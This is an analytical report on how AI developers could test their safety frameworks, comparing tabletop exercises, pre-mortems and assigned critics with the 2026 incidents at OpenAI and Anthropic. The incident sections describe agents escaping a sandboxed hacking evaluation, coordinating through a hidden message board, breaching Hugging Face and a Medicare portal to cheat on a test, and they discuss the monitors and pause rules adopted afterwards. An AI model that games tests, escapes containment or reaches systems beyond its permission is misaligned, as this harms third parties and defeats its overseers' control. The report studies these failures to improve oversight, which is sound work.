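A story in which a policy turns out well doesn't show that the policy is good. The group compares the requirement to write one to a construction bid, where the client may insist on a blueprint and structural calculations without promising the contract to everyone who submits them. Meeting this requirement would take little work for a safety framework, since a developer could write two pages on how its pause clause would play out, and a critic could critique them in an afternoon.

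### CISA's exercises with AI companies

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two AI exercises in 2024 through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry. The participants came from AI companies, security firms and government agencies. They mostly played themselves, working out how they would respond in their own jobs.

The first exercise took place in June at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI system and discussed how they would share information and coordinate a response. The second, held in September at Scale AI's headquarters in San Francisco, dealt with an AI security incident in the financial sector. About 150 participants commented on a draft of the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA published in January 2025.

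The first exercise gave CISA a basis for the playbook, and the second let participants try to use it and say where it needed work. The finished playbook explains what a company should report about an incident or vulnerability in an AI system, how CISA may use and share the information, and which legal protections apply. It includes checklists, which help when the person filling in the report is exhausted. The playbook credits the exercises only in general terms, so readers can't trace a particular checklist item to a problem found in San Francisco.

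This effort has the clearest link of the four between an exercise and a changed document. The organisers owned the procedure, people who would have to use it took part, and a revised text came out within four months. A developer could do the same with its framework.

The subject was narrow, though. The playbook covers the security of AI systems, such as attacks on them and flaws in them. It doesn't address when a model is too dangerous to release, or who inside a company can block its release. Sharing information is also voluntary, so a company could discover that its model had helped criminals and keep quiet to protect its business without departing from the playbook.

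Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, identifies a similar weakness in the government's position. Neither the Commerce Department's export-control bureau nor its AI standards centre can force AI developers to report incidents. Mehta proposes a clearinghouse that would send reports to specialist groups, each already committed to a playbook, so that somebody would be responsible for acting. One danger is that a jailbreak discovered at one company could work on similar systems elsewhere before any company has finished its own review. Mehta wants to begin with a voluntary pilot and test the system through exercises in which one team attacks and another defends. CISA's exercises are a useful precedent, but no exercise can show whether a company would volunteer bad news during a real incident.

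### FlowGPT

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. Senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played members of a cabinet, and a developer's decision-makers were not in the leading roles. Each session had 15 to 20 officials, for a total of 45 to 60.

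The scenario had two turns. In the first, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second turn, a competitor with equal capabilities and few safety constraints appeared. It was an open-weight model, so anyone could download and run it. A government can pressure a company it has funded, but it can't recall a file from thousands of private computers, so the second turn removed the leverage that players had in the first.

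Shamir and colleagues write that six issues dominated the discussions but list seven:

- When do AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis instead of a routine problem?
- How should a government act against a national champion it has publicly supported, when doing so means admitting its own failure?
- How can it manage the risk if it can't evaluate the model and depends on the developer's possibly biased assessment?
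- What can it do about misuse of an open-weight model?
- How can it protect critical infrastructure, for instance by restricting access to the model or simulating attacks?
- How can it use the crisis to pay for lasting improvements?
- Should it share intelligence only with close allies or also with potential adversaries?

The organisers built some of these issues into the scenario: the state funded FlowGPT's developer, nobody could reliably evaluate the model, and an open-weight rival would follow. Players in all three sessions predictably discussed them, so those discussions are little evidence of how likely such a crisis is.

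Without agreed triggers for escalation, the players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They couldn't set priorities because no agency had assessed beforehand how exposed the country's systems were. They found specific advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. International negotiations were too slow for the crisis. Many experts could have predicted each of these problems, but an official who has spent half an hour debating whether an event is a crisis may be more willing to agree on triggers in advance.

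The officials wanted clear thresholds, and developers' frameworks already contain some. Most of these don't suit the FlowGPT crisis because they describe what a model can do, and the crisis began when criminals used a model that could have been equally capable a month earlier. Mengesha argues that frameworks need triggers based on effects in the outside world and plans for when prevention fails. He also finds no explicit trigger or response for some other situations, such as a model that copies itself out of the company but can't improve itself afterwards. Each of these situations would make a good inject.

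The exercise would have tested a framework if the organisers had added the developer's chief executive, safety staff and written policy. Suppose FlowGPT's developer had adopted version 2 of OpenAI's framework. In the first turn, the cabinet asks the developer to restrict the model, and the players discover how quickly the company can decide. The second turn is more awkward because the open-weight rival could allow the developer to invoke the exception that lets it lower its own requirements.

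One condition of that exception is that the company stay more protective than its rival, which would be easy because the rival has few safety constraints. The cabinet would thus lose its leverage over the market in the same hour that its national champion gained an argument for weaker safeguards. Officials might still persuade the company to keep its protections, perhaps by threatening its funding, but only if they knew the exception existed.

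RAND has run a much larger series in the United States. Girven counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per run. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of one scenario, the Robot Insurgency, in which players formed a committee of the US National Security Council. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), also in *Infinite Potential*, held ten exercises with 119 participants on another scenario, the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. RAND publishes after-action reports on these exercises, so they are better documented than the other role-plays. The reports concern what the US government should do, so they too are evidence about the setting.

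### How much a role-play can prove

| Exercise | Roles | Size | Record | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Governments and AI companies | 43 games in the facilitators' analysis | Facilitators' reflections | Players' assumptions about an AI race |
| AI Futures | Governments, a company chief, the AI and others | Roughly 25 behind AI 2027, a dozen players in Adler's session | Individual accounts | Possible courses of rapid AI development |
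| CISA | Mostly participants' own jobs | Two exercises, with about 150 people commenting | A public playbook | Sharing information about AI security incidents |
| RAND in Europe | A national cabinet | Three sessions of 15 to 20 officials | A public research report | A government's readiness for AI-enabled attacks |

These numbers are small, but how much that matters depends on the claim. If two intelligent players read a rule differently, one session is enough to show that the rule is ambiguous. One session can also reveal a missing deputy or a form that nobody can fill in. But even 50 sessions wouldn't give the probability that a real company would pause, because the groups aren't a random sample and they play under the same rules with the same few facilitators.

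The organisers' choice of scenario is a more serious problem. The two AI Futures sessions described above ended in opposite ways, largely because the organisers had changed which government was worried. Someone who heard about only the first might conclude that a pause is achievable, or despair after hearing about only the second, but either reaction would mostly reflect what the organisers put in. Running several scenarios helps, as does publishing the script, so that readers can separate what players decided from what the organisers had told them.

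The AI Futures Project thinks that assigning roles offers some protection. Each player follows the incentives of one actor, so nobody can quietly make the others behave well. This is a real advantage over scenario writing, where a lone author can do that. One reader objected that the equilibrium assumption fails because national leaders often act from pride or on a whim. Players can imitate a proud president, but they would be guessing, and the result may depend on which players enjoy acting.

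Players also can't try strategies they haven't thought of. In a discussion of AI 2027, a reader suggested moves that had never come up in the team's games and was told that the players might have lacked imagination. The problem is worst for the player in the AI role. Adler pointed out that his plans were probably all worse than a superintelligence's. A human victory over him should therefore give a company little reassurance, but a safeguard that fails even against a person playing a superintelligence has a serious flaw.

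When a player tries something unusual, the facilitator has to decide within a minute or two whether it works. One player who had played both the AI Futures exercise and a shorter game complained about these improvised rulings and wished the simulations were more faithful. The same player thought the short game, which took an hour and a half, had taught roughly as much as the AI Futures exercise, which took more than six hours. Gruetzemacher's experience was the opposite, and RAND's two-hour format lies in between. Short games can be run more often and are easier for ministers to schedule. For testing a framework, though, the extra time in a longer game may be useful, because players need time to look things up and discover that the document doesn't answer their question.

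Critics of role-play often say that players have nothing at stake. This is harder to correct for because it can bias play in either direction. A player acting as chief executive may pause more readily than a real one because they face no pressure from investors, but may also race more recklessly because winning is fun and nobody dies if the gamble fails. The lack of stakes affects findings about procedure less. If players can't work out who has the authority to stop a training run, putting billions of dollars at risk wouldn't make it easier.

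Public accounts of the large AI games tend to focus on who would win a race and whether anyone would keep a promise, partly because this makes a better story, even though role-play is least convincing on these questions.

Organisers have begun to bring these games closer to AI companies. *Responding to the Unknown* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) describes an April 2025 symposium in Washington where participants worked through a possible loss of control at a frontier AI company. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* discusses The Endgame, a game by D. Scott Phoenix in which about 40 people played OpenAI, Anthropic, investors, the Chinese government and others over three rounds. After a preview in Berkeley, Phoenix was due to present it to some important AI executives at a conference. The reviewer, who had played in the preview, found the idea extremely interesting but the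 game too lightweight, partly because of the constraints of the audience and the time available.

An executive may well learn something from playing a competitor or the Chinese government for an afternoon. But to test their own company's framework, they would have to play themselves, with the framework open in front of them and a colleague taking notes.

Mengesha's proposal would give the note-taker plans to compare with the players' actions. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for them in advance. Each organisation would state what would trigger action, what it would do and which resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and overlaps, and might restrict access to the plans because they could be sensitive. Companies would have reasons to resist, since a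 precise plan limits their freedom and may reveal their priorities to competitors. But if a company had filed a plan to withdraw a model within a day and its own staff needed three days in the exercise, it couldn't blame the scenario writer for the delay.

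## What the incidents of 2026 showed about the companies' decision procedures

In 2026, real emergencies tested the procedures of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Their AI agents gained access to other organisations' computers while staff were training or evaluating the agents. Unlike players in an exercise, the people responding stood to lose real research and launches. An outsider can ask much the same questions about each incident as about a drill: whether the framework covered the event, who decided what to do, how long they took, and which rules changed afterwards.

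### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they left each other messages and reached the internet through a shared internal service that supplied their software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

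OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives enough dates to reconstruct what the staff knew:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance didn't reach the leaders who handled the July incidents |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
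| 5 July | Agents had overloaded the shared service and taken control of it | They rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | They asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of credentials | They investigated and began to stop ExploitGym |
| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to the Hugging Face breach | They told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

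OpenAI acted quickly after the alert of 19 July. It told Hugging Face within about a day and the public on 21 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. The delay came before the alert, which arrived eleven days after the agents had regained internet access on 8 July. Staff had first seen similar behaviour about six weeks before the attack.

The 27 June decision is the most instructive. According to OpenAI, the responders found that day that agents were using the shared service as a message board. Yet eight days later, the leaders in charge of the response didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. They seem to have treated the takeover as an ordinary security problem. Their repairs closed one route into the service and happened to wipe the messages, but the agents soon created a new board.

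OpenAI has described this failure in two slightly different ways. In the technical report, it writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day, it writes "should have" and admits that weaknesses in how staff escalated the warnings contributed to the incident. The blog post is more useful for judging the procedure, because "could have" leaves open whether anything was wrong with the procedure.

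### A danger below the thresholds

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework didn't clearly cover what happened. Its rule for "high" models applies to deployment, and OpenAI didn't plan to deploy the research model. Its rule for "critical" models also applies during development, but the first model OpenAI designated critical in cybersecurity was Astra in September, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. Neither rule therefore seems to have required stronger protection in July, so OpenAI's staff could have followed the framework and still had the breach.

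OpenAI had already considered the danger, though. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as "research categories", meaning possible risks for which the company was still developing threat models and tests. But a research category has no threshold that would require anyone to stop a run.

The order of steps in the framework is also a problem. Staff test a model to find out whether it needs stronger safeguards. The test can be the most dangerous moment, because staff don't yet know how capable the model is and have removed some of its usual restraints to get an accurate result. *Deployment corrections* (2023), an early proposal for emergency planning at AI companies, also concentrated on models already in use.

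The framework worked better with Astra. OpenAI slowed the model's development on 7 August because it couldn't rule out the critical level, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required this. An evaluation had pointed to a threshold named in the framework, and OpenAI acted before the result was certain.

The two-week pause in training that OpenAI announced on 18 August is weak evidence of how the company responds to an incident that its framework doesn't name, because outsiders can't tell whether the breach alone would have led to the pause. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It cited both the breach and Astra as reasons for urgency, but told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically",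 according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

### Who decided, and who has checked

OpenAI's report mentions on-call staff, responders and regular briefings for executives, but it attributes the most disruptive decisions, such as stopping all work on the research model, to the company as a whole. Readers can't tell whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended these decisions or whether anyone objected. OpenAI does say that its usual safety governance bodies have been reviewing the investigation and the repairs.

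METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, conducted the independent part of the investigation. According to the opening of their report, which beSpacific reposted, three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Their main findings concern the models. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board. The agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

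OpenAI had asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This period begins ten days after staff let the run continue and ends six days before the alert that exposed it. The only decision in the table from that week is the restart of the tests on 7 July. The public therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI to know what its staff did, although it has a fairly independent account of the agents' actions.

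A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for these "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. METR has called for companies to log such incidents and submit the worst to independent investigation. But according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the central questions METR proposes are about what motivated the model and how its training produced those motives. An investigator testing the framework would also interview the engineer who was on call on 27 June.

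That interview may have taken place inside the company. OpenAI wrote in August that it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response.

### New rules and another escape

Under OpenAI's new rule, its monitors page the safety, security and research teams when they raise one of the most severe alerts. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the default from June, when the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. It may be the most valuable of the changes, although the teams are expected, not required, to pause.

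OpenAI is also adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing incident response plan. The procedure will specify which behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. The company evidently had a plan in July but had not settled these questions clearly enough.

A real incident soon tested the new arrangements. On 20 September, a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

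The September response is better evidence of progress than OpenAI's replay of the July incident, because the September event was new. OpenAI acknowledges that it improved its monitors for such behaviour "using the hindsight of our investigation", and a monitor should do well on events that its designers have already studied. But the September figures come from OpenAI and don't include how long the reviewer took to reach a decision. The training run continued while the team investigated.

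Since November, OpenAI's Control Room has taken part of this decision away from the person on call by letting a monitoring model order the system to stop a run. If the Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests to the research models it covers until it works again, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Every task in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case.

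The framework has changed more slowly. When OpenAI announced the rewrite in August, most of the document dated back to 2023, according to Axios. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing frontier training, and that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". It was still using the old levels in early November, when it rated its new model GPT-6 Cyber "critical", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. At the end of November it proposed that all leading developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму*. But no rewritten framework seems to have come out by then.

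For now, OpenAI's new rules are mostly in blog posts, which makes it hard to know how firmly they bind the company. In its account of 18 November, OpenAI writes only that what it determines at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so an executive could comply without consulting the group.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI handled another incident less well. In June 2026, its agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August but did not report it to the Australian government until 10 September. In October, it admitted that it had handled the case badly.

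This incident mainly tested how OpenAI notifies victims. Whatever its monitoring had missed in June, OpenAI knew enough in August to notify the victim, but took at least ten days and possibly almost six weeks to do so. It had told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection. The circumstances may explain some of the difference. A company has less reason to hurry if the victim hasn't noticed anything, whereas Hugging Face had already announced its breach and was looking for the culprit. OpenAI also needed Hugging Face's help to make stolen credentials useless.

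OpenAI had also just identified the problem in its report of 26 August, in which it promised to clarify who makes the important decisions in an incident, including decisions about notifying the parties affected. It told the Australian government 15 days after the report. The new procedure may not have been in force yet, but the delay shows that a company gains little from knowing that a decision needs an owner until it assigns someone to make it.

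### Anthropic's test environments

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review transcripts of its own evaluations. The review began on 23 July, and a week later Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident, from April, had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This may be slightly too harsh, since Anthropic did review a sample of transcripts after its tests and a later sample might have included one of the incidents, though it had found none of them by July.

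The models hadn't needed to break out of the test environment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic explains that an outside evaluator's test environment had been left open to the internet by mistake, and that it had told the models they had no internet access. Anthropic had largely relied on that environment being set up correctly, without enough other protections in case it wasn't.

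Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models on an unstated date and briefly paused internal ones. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Before restarting its internal evaluations, it built a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen and alerts a person. It now asks outside testers to verify the setup before every evaluation, check that each task is solvable, and tell the model explicitly what it may not do. Most of the paused work had resumed by 31 August.

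These pauses slowed Anthropic down, and nobody outside the company appears to have forced them, which reflects well on the people involved in August. But Anthropic describes the pauses as choices to put safety before speed, and doesn't attribute them to its Responsible Scaling Policy or say who made them. Outsiders therefore have little basis for predicting what the company would do if a pause lasted six months, or if its competitors kept going.

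Anthropic's regular risk report was too slow to help. The company published one on 14 August, two weeks after disclosing the incidents, but it covered only the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The transcript review began eight days after that cut-off.

### What a rehearsal could have caught

The incidents didn't closely match the emergencies that the companies had once promised to rehearse. None of the three emergencies on Anthropic's 2025 list was an unreleased model attacking outsiders during a test, and OpenAI's 2023 promise didn't list any.

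Even so, a drill can help in an emergency it wasn't designed for. After the breach, OpenAI had to find and secure every copy of the family of models responsible. It reported that it had shut down all work with them by 23 July, but on 29 July it discovered another copy in use. A drill for stolen weights would also have required staff to locate every copy, and staff who had practised this might have found that one sooner.

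Neither company, in its published account of the incidents, credits an earlier drill with having helped or announces new drills for staff. Both plan more tests of their technical defences. Anthropic wants evaluators to instruct a model to try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, before the real evaluation starts. This would test the environment's containment but not the people who must respond when a model escapes.

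People can easily overestimate what a tabletop exercise would have achieved. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw suspicious network activity from a hacking test, where agents are supposed to behave like hackers. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts staff had correctly dismissed. Players who received the same alert in an exercise would know that the organisers had chosen it for a reason, and most would probably stop the run. A fairer exercise would hide the alert among a dozen harmless ones and penalise players for each run they stopped unnecessarily. Anthropic has had similar trouble outside emergencies. Its reviewers sometimes dismissed automated monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

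Anthropic's experience in spring 2026 is another reason not to expect too much of tabletop exercises. In early April, it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. The company now concedes that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. If that many capable people missed the danger during months of work, they could easily have missed it in an afternoon's exercise.

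Other gaps could have been found without predicting how the agents would behave. A researcher who sees something odd has to know whom to tell, the engineer on call has to be able to stop a run, and somebody has to be responsible for calling the victim. Players would run into these questions in almost any scenario, including one about stolen weights. Players in an exercise at OpenAI in the spring probably wouldn't have predicted the message board, but they could have discovered that a warning from a research team might never reach the people in charge of incidents.

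## What other fields show about pre-mortems, assigned critics and exercises

Nobody seems to have compared AI developers that test their frameworks with developers that don't, so we can only guess whether an exercise would have helped OpenAI. Other fields have a longer record. Psychologists have run controlled experiments on pre-mortems and on critics assigned to disagree, and governments have held exercises far larger than any that an AI company is known to have attempted. Most of the experiments are small, though, and the researchers usually measured what people thought of a plan rather than whether it worked.

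### The 30 percent claim

Advocates of pre-mortems often say that the method makes people 30 percent better at foreseeing problems. The claim comes from Klein, the psychologist who devised the method. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), he wrote that imagining that an outcome has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30 percent. He cited a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington.

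Mitchell and her colleagues found only that people who took an outcome as certain gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who merely considered that it might happen. Collins points out in *The premortem* that they didn't assess the quality of those reasons, so the experiment gives no basis for the word "correctly". Someone who would have listed ten causes of failure might list thirteen, and the extra three could include the one that matters or could be padding.

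Longer lists are still of some use to an AI developer, because a bad suggestion is usually quick to dismiss. But the experiment doesn't show that a pre-mortem would have found any particular danger.

In Klein's examples, who gives the reasons matters more than how many there are. One team was planning to supply algorithms to military planners. In its session, a member who had said nothing in the long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. In another session, a senior executive noticed that a project would miss an upcoming corporate review, though nobody had brought up time constraints in the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

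These people already had the information and needed an occasion to share it. Klein has everyone write privately for a few minutes and then read out one reason each, starting with the project manager, to show the others that criticism is welcome. The stories come from Klein, who invented the method and had no reason to include sessions in which nothing happened, but the mechanism is plausible and would apply to an AI company. A pre-mortem at OpenAI could have brought out the early sighting of the agents' message board if someone from the team that saw it had been in the room. But Klein designed the method for project teams, and a framework can fail because of something known only to a department that nobody thought to invite.

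### Lower confidence and better guesses

The most consistent finding about pre-mortems is that people are less confident in their plan afterward. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five approaches. According to Collins, students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence as those who listed pros and cons or only cons. The students then thought of solutions, and confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

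Nobody carried out the plan, so we don't know how much confidence it deserved, or whether these students had corrected their overconfidence and then repaired the plan. The pre-mortem group's confidence may also have recovered because that group had the most to regain. A more informative experiment would give some people a sound plan and others a badly flawed one. If a pre-mortem lowered confidence equally in both, it would make people more pessimistic without helping them tell good plans from bad ones.

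*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a similar effect with 53 students and a university's plan to make everyone change their email password after a possible security breach. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Only the pre-mortem group differed from the control group, by a large margin of about 0.8 standard deviations. In a second experiment with 43 students, working in a group rather than alone made no significant difference to confidence. With so few people, that is weak evidence that the two formats are equally good, but it gives a company some reason to try individual pre-mortems if employees are unlikely to be candid in front of their managers.

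Better evidence comes from an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), because they checked the quality of what people found. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. All the teams then worked on the same scenario, in which engineers add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that previously had only a contact fuse. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes to the plan.

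A panel of senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. A risk counted as a "quality" risk only if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed more effective changes. The scenario was based on a historical project whose planners had missed some potentially catastrophic risks, and the pre-mortem teams were also more likely to name those risks.

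That last result comes closest to what a developer would want from a pre-mortem, because the panel could compare the lists with what had gone wrong. But at that team size, 101 people make only about 20 teams, and all of them worked on one case. Fuses are also better understood than the behavior of a new AI model. An engineer can reason from physics about why a fuse might go off early, but few people would have predicted that some 1,200 agents would set up a message board and cooperate.

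AI developers could repeat this experiment with their own past incidents. Organisers could write a disguised description of the conditions before the July incident, give it to staff who didn't work on the case, and see which teams identify a shared software service as a way onto the internet. It would be hard to find participants who hadn't read about Hugging Face, but Anthropic and OpenAI must have had smaller incidents that never made the news and could be used instead.

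### Blaming the weather

Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reports a side effect from three preregistered studies and a pilot. Together they had 2,345 participants, far more than the other experiments. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some then imagined failing and listed at least two reasons for it. Others imagined success, imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing.

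Imagining failure again reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people also attributed more of their imagined failure to things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, than to their own skill or effort. Some of this is reasonable, since a basketball fan can't control who wins, but it is harder to justify when people explain why they will miss a health goal they chose themselves.

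In a pre-mortem, an AI company's staff could blame many outside causes, such as a rival launching first, the government failing to act, or a contractor leaving the test network open. The last of these has happened to Anthropic. A company that blames the contractor will look for a better one, whereas a company that blames itself for relying on the contractor will add protections that work even when a contractor makes a mistake. The organisers could ask participants to add, next to every outside cause, one thing the company could have done about it, though none of these studies tested that remedy.

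Gandhi also gave participants a chance to improve their results, for instance by doing research or changing their prediction. People who had done a pre-mortem were no more likely to take it. This seriously weakens the usual argument that lower confidence makes people more careful. The participants were individuals working online with little at stake, whereas a company can order somebody to act on a finding. But it apparently can't rely on the discomfort alone to make people act.

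In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams (68 people) that held pre-mortems early in a year-long project. On average, each team listed 17.8 reasons the project might fail and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Many of the reasons concerned the game's complexity, such as having too many levels, yet few teams simplified their game.

The teams may have been right to keep their ambitions, and without a comparison group nobody knows what they would have done otherwise. But the pattern should worry AI developers, because people seem to find it easier to add a precaution than to give up part of what they want to build. After a pre-mortem on a dangerous training run, a company might buy a better monitor and hire two more people to watch it, but drop the suggestion to train a smaller model. In Klein's procedure, the project manager reviews the list and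 decides how to strengthen the plan, so the person with the most invested in the project chooses what to fix. For a safety framework, someone who isn't responsible for the launch should make that choice.

Engineers at the Savannah River Site, a hazardous nuclear complex in South Carolina, found pre-mortems useful enough to keep holding them for almost eight years. EFCOG, a group of contractors that operate US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 pre-mortems held over that period and concluded that the technique was far better at drawing out risks. This isn't a neutral comparison, because the reviewers were practitioners examining a method that already had a good reputation at the site.

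### Assigned critics and real dissenters

In a pre-mortem, everyone criticises a plan for an hour. An organisation can also appoint one person as devil's advocate, to argue against the preferred option whatever they think of it. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of this technique found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't.

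The comparison there is between having a devil's advocate and having none. Later researchers compared assigned critics with people who really disagree, and the assigned critics did worse. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members had favoured the same option beforehand, and in others they had disagreed. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how much each group sought out information that supported its favoured option.

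Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. The researchers identified confidence as an important part of the explanation, presumably because people who have just learned that a colleague disagrees feel less certain and are more willing to look at unwelcome evidence. This gives some support to the idea that losing confidence can be useful, despite Gandhi's result. Doubt may have led to different behaviour here because the groups had to settle a disagreement, whereas Gandhi's participants worked alone.

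In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that people exposed to a genuine dissenter came up with more and better solutions than people exposed to someone playing devil's advocate. This is probably because everyone knows a devil's advocate will stop when the meeting ends, so the group needn't wonder why an intelligent colleague believes something inconvenient, and the critic risks nothing by arguing for it. Nemeth has since advised against the technique, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*.

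Dissenters can help even when they are wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. No member had enough information to identify the best candidate alone, so the group had to combine what its members knew. Groups that began by agreeing on a wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Those that began with a disagreement did better, even if no member had initially preferred the right candidate, because members had to explain their preferences to each other and the missing facts came out.

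A decision to launch an AI model could easily have the same structure. The evaluators know that the model sometimes recognises tests, the security staff know that one copy runs on a poorly monitored server, and the product team knows that a partner already has access. Each fact looks tolerable alone. If the heads of all three teams want to launch, they may agree in ten minutes without putting the facts together. Even someone who opposed the launch for a bad reason would at least make them explain why they want to go ahead.

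The case against assigned critics is weaker than these results suggest. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) describes an experiment in which groups of three repeatedly divided money between two options. Groups that disagreed from the beginning and also used a devil's advocate had a weaker tendency to keep investing in a losing course of action. The role may give a real disagreement enough time and attention to affect the decision, in which case a devil's advocate would be useful alongside a real dissenter but a poor replacement for one.

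An AI developer could apply this with little effort. Before a meeting about a launch or a risk report, everyone would privately write down whether they would go ahead. The organiser would then make sure that at least one person who actually opposes going ahead takes part and is formally responsible for presenting the case against it. If nobody is opposed, the company could invite an outsider who is. Similarly, if a second team writes the strongest case against a model's safety, the company should look for writers who actually doubt that the model is safe, instead of assigning whoever is available.

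How much the critics differ from each other also matters. De Dreu and Weingart cite research in which teams of advisers were more valuable when their recommendations weren't closely correlated, because advisers who always agree are redundant. METR's reviewers, who saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review early in the 2025 pilot, could have written down their first objections before opening it.

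These experiments only partly apply to a company. The participants typically had little at stake in the hiring or investment case they disagreed about, while an employee who opposes a launch may be risking a promotion and a large amount of stock. De Dreu and Weingart also note that the benefits of disagreement break down quickly as conflict becomes more intense. A critic who thinks the evaluators tested the wrong thing might improve a launch decision. Some of the harshest readers of the frameworks more or less think the companies shouldn't exist, and although they are genuine dissenters too, hearing from them might lead executives to stop listening to everyone who sounds similar.

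The experiments also involve groups that decide together, whereas OpenAI's leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group. Even the best-designed disagreement inside that group may therefore never affect the outcome. For the dissent to influence the decision, the chief executive would have to hear it in person.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

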